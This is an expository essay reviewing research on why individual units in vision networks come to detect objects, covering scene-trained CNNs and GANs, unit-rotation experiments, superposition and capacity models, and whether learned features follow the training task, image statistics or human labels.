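The scene networks all learned from labels for hundreds of kinds of place. To find out whether object units depend on such labels, Bau and colleagues (2020) looked for these units in a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network that learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training improves the generator by making its pictures harder to tell from photographs. The generator they studied learned from 2.21 million unlabeled kitchen photographs.

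Of the 512 units in one of the generator's middle layers, 19 matched objects and 41 matched object parts. These units become active before the picture exists, so they don't detect anything. The researchers instead compared each unit's active region with the objects in the finished picture. To test whether such units affect the picture, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a second generator, trained on photographs of churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been.

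Object units can therefore form without scene labels. An object also doesn't have to help distinguish scenes to get a unit, since every training picture showed a kitchen. The 2014 paper's claim that only informative objects will get detectors can hold at most for networks that classify scenes.

The kitchen result is still compatible with the objective shaping the units. A generator that could not draw ovens or chairs would produce pictures that are easy to recognise as fake, and the kitchen generator had several units matching each of these objects. But an object's importance for this task probably depends heavily on how often it appears in kitchens, so the effects of the objective and frequency are hard to separate. As with Places, people also helped decide which photographs belonged to the category.

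### The same images with different labels

An experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by training several copies of one network on the same photographs, from the same random starting weights, but with a different set of labels for each copy. Suppose bedrooms, kitchens, offices and streets are equally common, with walls, beds and clocks distributed as in the earlier example. One copy learns all four scene names, while another learns only whether a picture shows an indoor scene or a street.

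| Object | Share of pictures | Information about the four names (bits) | Information about indoors or street (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Bed | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Clock | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are the same, so each object is as frequent as before, but the bed goes from being more informative than the wall to being much less informative. If networks develop units for frequent objects, the two networks should have similar units. If they develop units for discriminative objects, the second network should have fewer units for beds, or none. With real photographs, one could calculate how much each object's informativeness changes between the two sets of labels and correlate that with the change in its number of units.

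Nobody seems to have published this experiment with scene photographs and a count of object units, but a control in the sound study comes close. Owens and colleagues replaced the sound groups with groups based on the pictures' textures. They counted how often each of 512 small visual patterns occurred in each frame, clustered the frames by these counts and trained a variation of the same network to predict the group. This network's units responded mostly to things like grass and water, and rarely to objects. Its features were also less useful for recognising objects, scoring 37.5 on a standard test against 45.8 for the sound network.

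This is the best evidence so far that the labels affect whether objects get units. Both networks learned from frames of the same videos, and neither had labels written by people. Owens and colleagues suggest that the texture groups were too easy to predict, because a network can do it by measuring textures, without recognising anything. Sounds stay much the same when the lighting or camera angle changes, so a network that predicts them has to ignore such changes.

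The control still has two weaknesses. The researchers don't give the number of object units in the texture network, so "rarely" can't be compared with the other totals. Also, the sound network trained on only about half the frames, because the researchers removed those whose sound was far from the centre of its group. If they applied the same rule to the texture groups, they would have removed a different half, so the two networks' training pictures would have only partly overlapped.

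The AudioSet part of the study came even closer to answering this question, because the researchers trained networks on the same 962,892 frames with different labels, either groups of similar sounds or human labels such as "speech" and "vehicle". The human labels produced better features for recognising objects (55.6 against 47.5 on the same test). But the researchers counted object units only in the network trained on sound groups, so we can't tell whether the human labels changed which objects had units.

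*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained separate networks on the same artificial images, each of which combined a shape, a texture and a colour. Each network learned to name only one of these three properties. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read each property from the network's responses, and did the same with an untrained network. The property a network had learned to name was easier to read than in the untrained network, while the other two were harder to read. Changing only the labels therefore changed what the network represented.

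In some training sets, however, two properties predicted the correct label equally well, so a network could have used either. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on such data, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. Something other than the training objective must have produced this preference, perhaps the network's design or how easily it can detect each property.

The images can also change what a network learns when the labels stay the same. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a standard ResNet-50 a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which it classified as "Indian elephant". When they trained the same architecture on a restyled version of ImageNet, in which an object's original texture no longer helps to identify it, the network relied on shape instead. The difference in pictures is therefore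 a serious alternative explanation for the differences between the Places and ImageNet networks.

These last two studies support the claim that labels and images both affect what a network represents, but they don't show which objects would get units of their own, because neither study counts units. A simple classifier can detect a property from a combination of hundreds of units even if no single unit responds to it, and a network can base its answers on shape without having a unit for any particular shape.

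## Why would a useful object get a unit of its own?

A scene network can encode beds without a bed unit, because its later layers can combine many units that each carry a little information about beds. Training reduces the error in predicting scene labels, which explains why the network learns to encode beds but not why a single unit carries so much of that information.

### How the label error favours some objects

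Training lowers the average error over all the training pictures, so the benefit of encoding an object depends on how often it improves the prediction and by how much. In the earlier example of four equally common scenes, a network that ignores the picture has an error of 2 bits. If the network detects one object and adjusts its probabilities correctly, its average error falls by the information that the object carries:

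$$\text{fall in error} = p\,g_{\text{present}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{absent}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, and each $g$ is the average drop in error, in bits, over either the pictures with the object or those without it.

| Object | Share of pictures with it | Fall in error when present | Fall in error when absent | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
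| Bed | 0.225 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Clock | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stapler | 0.0125 | 2 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

The effects of frequency and usefulness multiply, so we should expect the number of units that detect an object to correlate with both the object's frequency and its most-informative count, as it did in 2014.

The benefit also depends on what the network already encodes. Pillows, which appeared in 85% of bedrooms, carry 0.59 bits of information by themselves. If pillows and beds appear independently within bedrooms, detecting pillows lowers the error by only another 0.13 bits in a network that already detects beds. Pillows then help only in pictures without a bed.

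### Rotating the units

At each position in a picture, conv5 produces 256 responses, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating this space gives 256 new axes, each a mixture of the old ones. With only a bed unit and a tree unit, whose responses are $b$ and $t$, a rotation of 45 degrees gives

$$u_1 = \frac{b+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{t-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

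The first new unit responds equally to beds and trees, so it is not a detector for either. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can recover $b$ as $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $t$ as $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to all 256 conv5 units of the Places network, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. If single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, as earlier research had suggested, the rotated units would have matched different concepts but about as many of them. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 365 scene categories. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

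They then tested whether a network could learn to name scenes from rotated units. They took the AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, which was 50.3% accurate, and kept everything up to pool5 fixed. They retrained the later layers from random weights, once with the pool5 responses rotated and once without. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore name scenes almost equally well from units that match far fewer concepts, so the label error alone doesn't determine which directions in this space are units.

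Judging units only by the examples that activate them most may hide the effect of rotation. For some concepts, such as heads, the pictures that most activated a rotated unit looked just as consistent as those for an original unit, and only IoU over the whole dataset revealed the difference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in BERT, a language model. People found a common pattern in the top sentences for 80% of single coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

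### Why single units might have an advantage

An ordinary AlexNet could not have learned these exact rotated units, because it replaces negative responses with zero after each convolution. In the retraining test, the researchers rotated the responses after that step. If the convolution itself produced the mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$, the network would lose information. Suppose a picture gives $b = 10$ and $t = 10$. The mixed responses are then 14.1 and 0. A picture with $b = 20$ and $t = 0$ gives 14.1 and −14.1, and the network replaces the negative number with zero. Both pictures then produce the same responses, although only one contains a tree, whereas separate bed and tree units would distinguish them.

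*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a layer has a "privileged basis" if something in the network's design, such as this step, makes its axes different from other directions. According to the paper, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. A word embedding, which represents a word as a list of numbers, usually has no such step, so one can rotate it and adjust the next layer's weights to match without changing the network's output.

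On this account, the label error determines what is worth encoding, and the network's design makes single units a convenient way to encode it. The rotation experiment fits this account but doesn't test it. A direct test would compare scene networks trained with and without a step that acts on each unit separately.

### Other changes that affect the number of detectors

Zhou and colleagues also varied the training and design of the Places AlexNet. New random starting weights gave similar totals, while batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors. Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units added many concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

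Dropout also affects which detectors form. The standard network uses it in its fully connected layers. When the researchers removed it, conv5 had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. In the 2018 ablation study, adding dropout to conv5 also reduced the number of matching units, so its effect depends on which layer it is applied to.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which would have effects like those of their random rotation. This is plausible but untested. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't mix units, so any rotation would have to come from how the weights change during training.

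Width may not explain all of the increase at 768 units, because the wider networks differed in other ways too. The researchers trained them on 365 scene categories instead of 205, removed the fully connected layers and linked the average response of each conv5 unit directly to the scene labels. In another version, they also tripled the number of units in every earlier layer except conv1, which produced more detectors in those layers and raised accuracy by about 0.5 points.

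### Sharing when units are scarce

If a layer has fewer units than there are useful features, it can leave some features out or represent several with the same units. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition can produce polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

Shi and colleagues use a simple example to show why sharing can work. A network has two features to store but only one number to store them in. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network stores $f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A later step interprets a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network misses both. The average error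 is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature gives an average error of $p$, because the network misses the second whenever it is present. Sharing is better if $p$ is below one half. If each feature is present in 1% of pictures, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

Importance changes the result. Suppose that missing the first feature costs $v$ times as much as missing the second. Sharing then costs $(v+1)p^2$, while ignoring the second feature still costs $p$, so sharing is better only if

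$$v < \frac{1}{p} - 1$$

For two features that are each present in 10% of pictures, the number should represent only the first if it is more than 9 times as important as the second. For features present in 1% of pictures, the first would have to be more than 99 times as important.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in small trained networks. One of their models receives ten numbers, each representing a feature. It passes them through five units that replace negative responses with zero, and is trained to reconstruct the ten numbers. Errors on each feature count 0.75 times as much as errors on the one before it. The researchers varied how often features were present, trained 1,000 networks at each setting and examined the one with the lowest error.

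| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |

When features are present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important each have their own unit, the next three share two units, and the network does not represent the last four. Of the three that share, one activates both units, one activates the first and suppresses the second, and one does the reverse. Later weights can distinguish these features by which units respond. If the two features with opposite effects appear together at equal strength, they cancel and the network detects neither.

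### Dividing a layer's capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this kind of division in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If $W_i$ is the list of weights from feature $i$ to the units, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The product $W_i \cdot W_j$ measures how much two features overlap, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Two equally strong features that share one dimension each have a capacity of 1/2. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The total capacity can't exceed the number of units, $D$.

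A feature's marginal gain is how much the error would fall if the feature received slightly more capacity. Moving capacity from a feature with a lower gain to one with a higher gain reduces the error, so in the best allocation, features that share dimensions have equal gains. A feature with a full dimension may still have a higher gain, because its capacity can't exceed 1, and an ignored feature has a lower gain even at zero capacity.

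Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a small model. The correct answer is a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the model has fewer units than features. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. For $k$ above 3, the best capacity is

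$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number $\lambda$ is set so that the capacities add up to $D$.

If there are three units, a kurtosis of 5, and five features with importances 6, 5, 3, 3 and 1, the marginal gain is $8v_i^2/(1+C_i)^2$, which falls as a feature receives more capacity.

| Importance | Gain at zero capacity | Gain at full capacity | Best capacity | Gain at best capacity |
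|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 288 | 72 | 1 | 72 |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose we hand out the three dimensions a little at a time, always to the feature with the highest marginal gain. The most important feature receives capacity first, and the second starts to receive it when the first one's gain has fallen to 200. At a gain of 72, the first has a full dimension and the two features of importance 3 start to receive capacity. At 50, the second also has a full dimension and the two features of importance 3 have 0.2 each. They split the remaining 0.6 equally, so each ends up with 0.5. The last feature receives nothing because its gain never exceeds 8.

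How often features are present also affects the allocation. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, so a kurtosis of 5 corresponds to a feature present 36% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other frequencies gives the following capacities.

| Importance | Present more than 60% of the time | Present 36% | Present 3.6% |
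|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

In the first column, one of the two equally important features gets a full dimension and the other gets none. When features are rarer, they share dimensions more, and even the least important feature gets some capacity.

But an object that gets a full dimension may still be spread across several units. Rotating the units changes neither the capacities nor the output of this model, because the output depends only on the sum of the units' squared responses. The model can therefore explain why beds might have a direction of their own, but not why that direction would line up with one unit. In Elhage and colleagues' ten-feature model, features do line up with units, because each unit replaces negative responses with zero.

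### How far do these models apply to scene networks?

Neither model is a scene network. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce its input, and Scherlis and colleagues had theirs compute a fixed sum. In the cases described here, the researchers specified the features in advance, fixed their importance, and made them independent and equally frequent. Objects in photographs meet none of these conditions. The pillow example shows that the value of detecting one object can depend heavily on whether the network detects another.

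Correlated features can also merge. Elhage and colleagues found that if a model has room for only one of two correlated features, it represents a combination of both and ignores the difference between them. A scene network might likewise have a unit for beds with pillows, and people would probably label that unit "bed".

In scene networks, how often an object appears matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues from the conditions for superposition that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Lighthouses are rare in SUN but very important for one scene category, which may explain why the Places network has a lighthouse unit. That unit may also respond to other things. The 2014 method and Network Dissection each give a unit a single main label, so a shared unit can look like a dedicated one. In a GoogLeNet trained on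 scenes, Zhou and colleagues found one unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations, and the objects in each pair look alike, so the units may be responding to a shared shape rather than to unrelated features.

Capacity also can't explain why buildings have 15 units, since no feature can have a capacity above 1. Those units may respond to different features that people call "building", or several may carry the same information. The models described here don't include any benefit from duplicate units.

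The experiments with wider networks come closest to testing scarcity in scene networks. In a version of Elhage and colleagues' model with many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features represented. In the scene network, the number of concepts largely stopped growing at 768 units. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that few others help with naming scenes. The count also excludes concepts missing from Broden. Scarcity may therefore limit the 256-unit layer, but it doesn't seem to be the main limit at 2,048 units.

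Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They also point out a weakness in their ten-feature model, where replacing negative responses with zero in the middle layer doesn't help with the task. If the model can add a constant to each unit, it makes all the responses positive, so this step has no effect. In a scene network, the same step helps later layers compute things they could not compute from sums alone.

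### Other causes of polysemantic units

A unit can respond to several unrelated things even if the layer has room for every feature. One possible cause is that the features have separate directions that don't line up with the units. Another is chance in the random starting weights. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on simple models with at least as many units as features, where these weights can lead several features to the same unit. Noise, or a penalty that encourages few units to respond, can then keep them there. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the mathematics implies that a constant fraction of features share units in this way, even when units outnumber features. Noise during training may also favour spreading a feature redundantly over several units.

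These causes lead to different predictions for the Places network. If rotation were the main cause, some other set of axes should match more concepts than the original units. Zhou and colleagues tried only random rotations, which reduced the number of detectors, and did not search for better axes. If chance were the main cause, different objects should share units after each random restart. The restarts gave similar totals, but the researchers don't report which objects had units each time. If scarcity were the main cause, adding units should separate features that had shared one. The growth to 768 units is consistent with this, but the number of distinct concepts doesn't show whether separate units replaced any particular shared one.

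There is some evidence for scarcity in other networks. In an experiment on artificial logic tasks, Shi and colleagues split units into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. The units became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, most where many features had shared each unit. Accuracy also improved in convolutional networks.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic units in a trained network. To calculate capacities, researchers need to know the features and their directions. They can choose or inspect these in a toy model but have to estimate them in a trained one. They often do so by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's responses as combinations of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoder can split one feature into several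 or merge several into one, so it may find more or fewer directions than there are features in the original network.

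## Does this show that features follow the objective rather than human categories?

The 2014 finding suggests an argument about where a network's features come from:

1. Nobody gave the Places network any object labels.
2. The objects that have units are the ones that help to name scenes.
3. Objects that don't help to name scenes have no units.
4. Therefore the task selects the features, and people's list of objects does not.

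Zhou and colleagues assert the third step in their conclusion, writing that "only informative objects for specific scene recognition tasks will emerge". Their evidence is a correlation of 0.84 between the number of units that detect an object and the number of scene categories for which that object is the most informative. A correlation can't establish that unhelpful objects have no units. Suppose ten objects are the best cue for 10, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 scene categories, and have 10, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units. The correlation is 0.99, even though the five objects that are never the best cue each have a unit.

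The third step also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the unit counts cover only objects that people can name. Comparing beds with lamps and chairs can show which nameable objects get units, but not whether the network also has features that don't match any nameable object.

### What a scene name reveals about objects

The first step is literally true, but scene names are human categories too, and many refer to what people do with particular objects. If someone replaced the bed in a bedroom with a desk, most people would call the room an office. Zhou and colleagues write that scene categories are defined by the objects they contain and, to some extent, by how those objects are arranged.

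A scene name can already contain much of the information in an object label. In the earlier example of four equally common scenes, beds appear in 22.5% of pictures, so there are 0.77 bits of uncertainty about whether a given picture has one. Learning whether a picture contains a bed removes 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the scene. Because information is symmetric, learning the scene also removes 0.65 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a bed. The scene name therefore supplies 85% of the information that a "bed" or "no bed" label would.

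| Object | Uncertainty about its presence (bits) | Information from the scene name (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.88 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Bed | 0.77 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Clock | 0.72 | 0 | 0% |
| Stapler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 26% |

Measured in bits, an object's usefulness for naming scenes equals the amount that scene names reveal about the object. Units would therefore go to useful objects whether the task selected the features or the network learned from partial object labels that people unintentionally supplied through the scene names. The most-informative count is a cruder measure of usefulness, and it can't distinguish these explanations either.

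The scene label "bedroom" doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the bed, so the network had to learn to locate the bed in pictures that also contain walls, lamps and pillows. Locating objects is the part of the finding that depends least on human labels.

### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues found an airplane unit in the scene-trained VGG-16 (IoU 9.0%, and 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet). This unit is harder to explain by the training labels alone, because they include five kinds of aviation scene (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway) but no label for airplanes.

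The unit groups pictures that the training labels separate, such as hangars and runways, so the network didn't simply copy one of its labels. But people built all five kinds of place for airplanes, so the human concept of an airplane could still have reached the network through the labels. For example, if airplanes appear in 60% of the pictures in those five categories and in no pictures from the other 360, the scene name supplies 81% of the information that an airplane label would.

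Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that such units represent concepts at all. He requires that a unit respond when the concept is present, and that removing the unit take away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He considers an IoU cutoff of 0.04 far too low for the first requirement, and notes that even the best examples in the original Network Dissection paper reach only about 0.3.

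A low IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the object's size. If airplanes fill 15% of each picture that contains one, then with the frequencies above they cover about 0.12% of all pixels. The unit counts as active on 1% of pixels in the test, so its IoU could not exceed 0.12. A score of 0.09 would mean that the unit covers about three-quarters of the airplane area, which is a good share, but that about 91% of its active area lies on other things. The name "airplane unit" would then describe only part of what it responds to.

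On the second condition, Freiesleben points out that removing a single unit in the 2018 ablation study reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average. Up to 37 units in a ResNet match airplanes, and he expects removing all of them would do little harm. The 2020 ablations give some reason to doubt this, since removing a scene's 20 most important units together brought the network close to chance on that scene. However, the researchers chose those units for their importance to the scene, not because they all matched one object.

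### Units that split or merge human categories

In the Places network, units for the same object respond to different versions of it. Each of the 6 lamp units responds to a particular type of lamp, and the 9 units for people respond to people at different scales or doing different things. This suggests that the network did not simply adopt human categories, because then the units for one object should respond to much the same things.

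The lamp units are weak evidence against human categories, because people also distinguish types of lamp. The separate units for people at different sizes are better evidence, since English has no ordinary word for a person who takes up a tenth of a photograph. However, these separate units may result from the network's design. A filter has fixed weights, so it matches a pattern at roughly one size, and a person who appears twice as tall in the image forms a different pattern. A convolutional network might therefore need several units for people whatever its task.

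Other units merge things that people separate. Zhou and colleagues found one GoogLeNet unit for both horses and dogs, and another for both white ellipsoids and jets. The first may match a broader human category, "animals", but white ellipsoids and jets have only their appearance in common. Scene training could well produce the second unit if few scene photographs contain other white ellipsoids, because confusing them with jets would then hardly increase the error. But Zhou and colleagues show only the four pictures that activate each unit most, which is too few to tell how reliably either unit responds to both things.

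How well a unit matches a human category also depends on how much of its response one counts. Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for a unit that detected paintings and another that detected horses. Each unit matched its object best when they counted only the top 0.5% of responses, but both matched the colour brown best when they included weaker responses. The next layer receives the weaker responses too, so "brown things, especially horses" may describe the horse unit's contribution more accurately.

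Some useful features may have no convenient name. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept missing from Broden. A corner probably helps distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but a unit for it would not count as an object detector. They also point out that a unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, could score too low on "chair" to count.

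### Three accounts of where object units come from

There are at least three explanations for why a network has a unit for beds. On the task account, the unit forms because detecting beds reduces the training error. On the image-statistics account, it forms because beds are a common and regular pattern in photographs, which a network would learn whatever its task. On the human-labels account, the network learns the objects people name because its training labels already follow human categories.

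| Account | A frequent object that doesn't help with the task | A useful pattern without a name | The same pictures with scene labels merged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | No unit | A unit | Units for whatever distinguishes the new groups |
| Image statistics | A unit | A unit if the pattern is common | Much the same units as before |
| Human labels | No unit | No unit | Fewer units that match named objects |

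A frequent object that doesn't help to name scenes, such as the clock in the earlier example, can only test the image-statistics account. It can't separate the task account from the human-labels account, because scene names carry no information about such an object.

Real objects are less clear-cut than the clock. Books are among the 23 most frequent objects in SUN but have no unit on the 2014 chart, which counts against explaining units by frequency alone. But books also remained in 68% of the bookstore pictures after objects less important to the network were removed, so they seem to be useful, and on the simplest version of the task account they should have had a unit.

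### The case for image statistics

Networks can develop units for recognisable things without labels. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports units for human faces, cat faces and human bodies in a network trained on unlabelled pictures from YouTube, where, according to the paper, cats and body parts are common. The best unit for cat faces classified them with 74.8% accuracy, and the best unit for human bodies reached 76.7%. About 35% of the test pictures were positive examples, so always answering "no" would have been right about 65% of the time. Both units did clearly better than that, but they were far from perfect detectors.

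Different networks also develop similar units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched units across eight vision models that had been trained with category labels, with text, on pictures alone or to generate pictures. The researchers conclude that certain visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world" and that networks can learn them without semantic labels.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended this to much larger models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same pictures through two models, correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other, and kept the pairs in which each unit was the other's closest match. Most of these models are transformers, so a "unit" here is one number that a layer computes at each position, not a convolutional filter. Untrained networks had very few matched pairs, so the matches come from training.

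In the trained vision models, the number of shared units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would have three to five times as many shared ones, so their share of all units would fall by half or more. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each unit's 20 most activating pictures had a single theme. As the models grew, a single theme became more common among shared units and less common among the others.

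To explain this pattern, Dravid and colleagues rank features by importance and assume that importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. When a network divides a limited capacity among its features in the best way, the degree to which feature $r$ dominates a single unit is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features above the cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows with the number of units $N$ roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 2, a network needs four times as many units to give twice as many features a clean unit. These important features are the ones that different networks should share.

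This model works regardless of what makes a feature rank as important. Dravid and colleagues mention frequency, predictiveness and task relevance together, so their result doesn't favour image statistics over the task. The networks may share features because the world contains them, or because the same features are useful for many tasks. These explanations are hard to tell apart when a network trains without labels, because its task then depends only on the pictures. Human categories also play a part in the comparison, because Dravid and colleagues did the matching with pictures that a generator produced from ImageNet's category labels.

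### The case for human labels

People can name most of the features that networks share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 22,248 object pictures were to one another in each of 162 models' representations. They reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a value, and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. Crowd workers then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by the kind of object or a related concept.

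On the human-labels account, dimensions recur across these models because people chose what nearly all the models learned. At least 64 of the 162 models learned to name the same 1,000 ImageNet categories, so a dimension that follows those categories is likely to appear in many of them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models suit tasks people find useful and that their pictures show everyday objects. They also examined nine models trained further to match human judgements of similarity, and eight of these came to share more of their dimensions with other models.

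People and networks might also agree because both track divisions that exist independently of them. Philosophers call these natural kinds, and the chemical elements are a standard example. Freiesleben notes that if networks develop the same concepts as people, that would suggest people also form concepts to solve prediction problems, rather than having an innate ability to find natural kinds. On that view, human categories and features learned for a task would agree because they have a similar origin, and it would be misleading to ask which a network follows. This is more plausible for trees and dogs than for beds and lamps, which people designed for their own purposes.

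However, the dimensions that people couldn't interpret also mattered. Mahner and colleagues measured how much worse they could reconstruct a model's similarities without each dimension, and found that this loss was almost unrelated to how widely models shared the dimension (a correlation of 0.01). A substantial part of what distinguishes pictures within a model therefore has no obvious human description.

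### The case for the task

Networks also learn useful patterns that people don't rely on. Freiesleben discusses work by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, in which a change too slight for people to notice makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that some of the patterns behind these errors reliably predict the correct category in ordinary pictures, including new ones. Freiesleben's example is a texture typical of sweaters, which a network could use even though people recognise a sweater by its shape. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

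The task account predicts such patterns, unlike the human-labels account. The image-statistics account is compatible with them if they are common enough. The evidence is about what whole networks rely on, so it doesn't establish that any of these patterns has a unit that detects it.

Mahner and colleagues isolated the effect of the task more directly by comparing 25 networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating geometry or classifying objects. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the differences among 23 of the networks. Image statistics alone can't explain these differences, because all the networks were trained on the same pictures.

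The measure favours networks trained to classify objects, though, because it counts matches with the other models in the collection, many of which are classifiers. The scores in this group were also low, averaging 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models.

The training images also have an effect. Among four networks that differed only in training data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Across their other comparisons, Mahner and colleagues found that no single factor, whether design, objective or data, explained which dimensions models share.

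### Merging labels at random

The three accounts differ most clearly over what happens when labels no longer follow human categories. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten image categories into five essentially arbitrary pairs. Airplanes and dogs shared one label, for example, and cats and ships another. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels was not required to distinguish airplanes from dogs.

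The network still distinguished the ten original categories. In its last layer before the output, responses to the pictures formed five tight groups, as the labels required, but each group contained two smaller clusters that matched the original categories. Yang and colleagues used an automatic procedure to find these clusters, then trained a simple classifier to recognise all ten. It was 93% accurate on new pictures, about as good as a network trained on the original labels. Early in training, the responses formed ten clusters, and the five groups appeared later.

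This counts against a simple version of the human-labels account, since the categories still appeared in a network whose labels did not match them. It seems to support the image-statistics account, but the task account can also explain it. No visual feature is common to airplanes and dogs but absent from the other pictures, so a network that has to recognise "airplane or dog" must learn to recognise each of them.

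When the categories in a group look alike, the network can treat them as one. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories fall into 20 natural groups, using one label per group. Bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters. The network did separate bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains, which had the same label but look quite different. With random groups, it separated the categories within each group much better.

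A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that a network trained with broad labels learns the features common to each label's members but virtually none of the finer ones, while training with more specific labels teaches it both. Yang and colleagues prove that a small network can keep two clusters separate under one label, but in their setting the clusters have no direction in common. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether a label's members share a feature that is enough to identify them.

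None of this work counts detector units, so the clusters could depend on small differences spread over many units, with no single unit for airplanes. Yang and colleagues found the clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Like AlexNet, VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, so the result may not apply to the network in the 2014 study.

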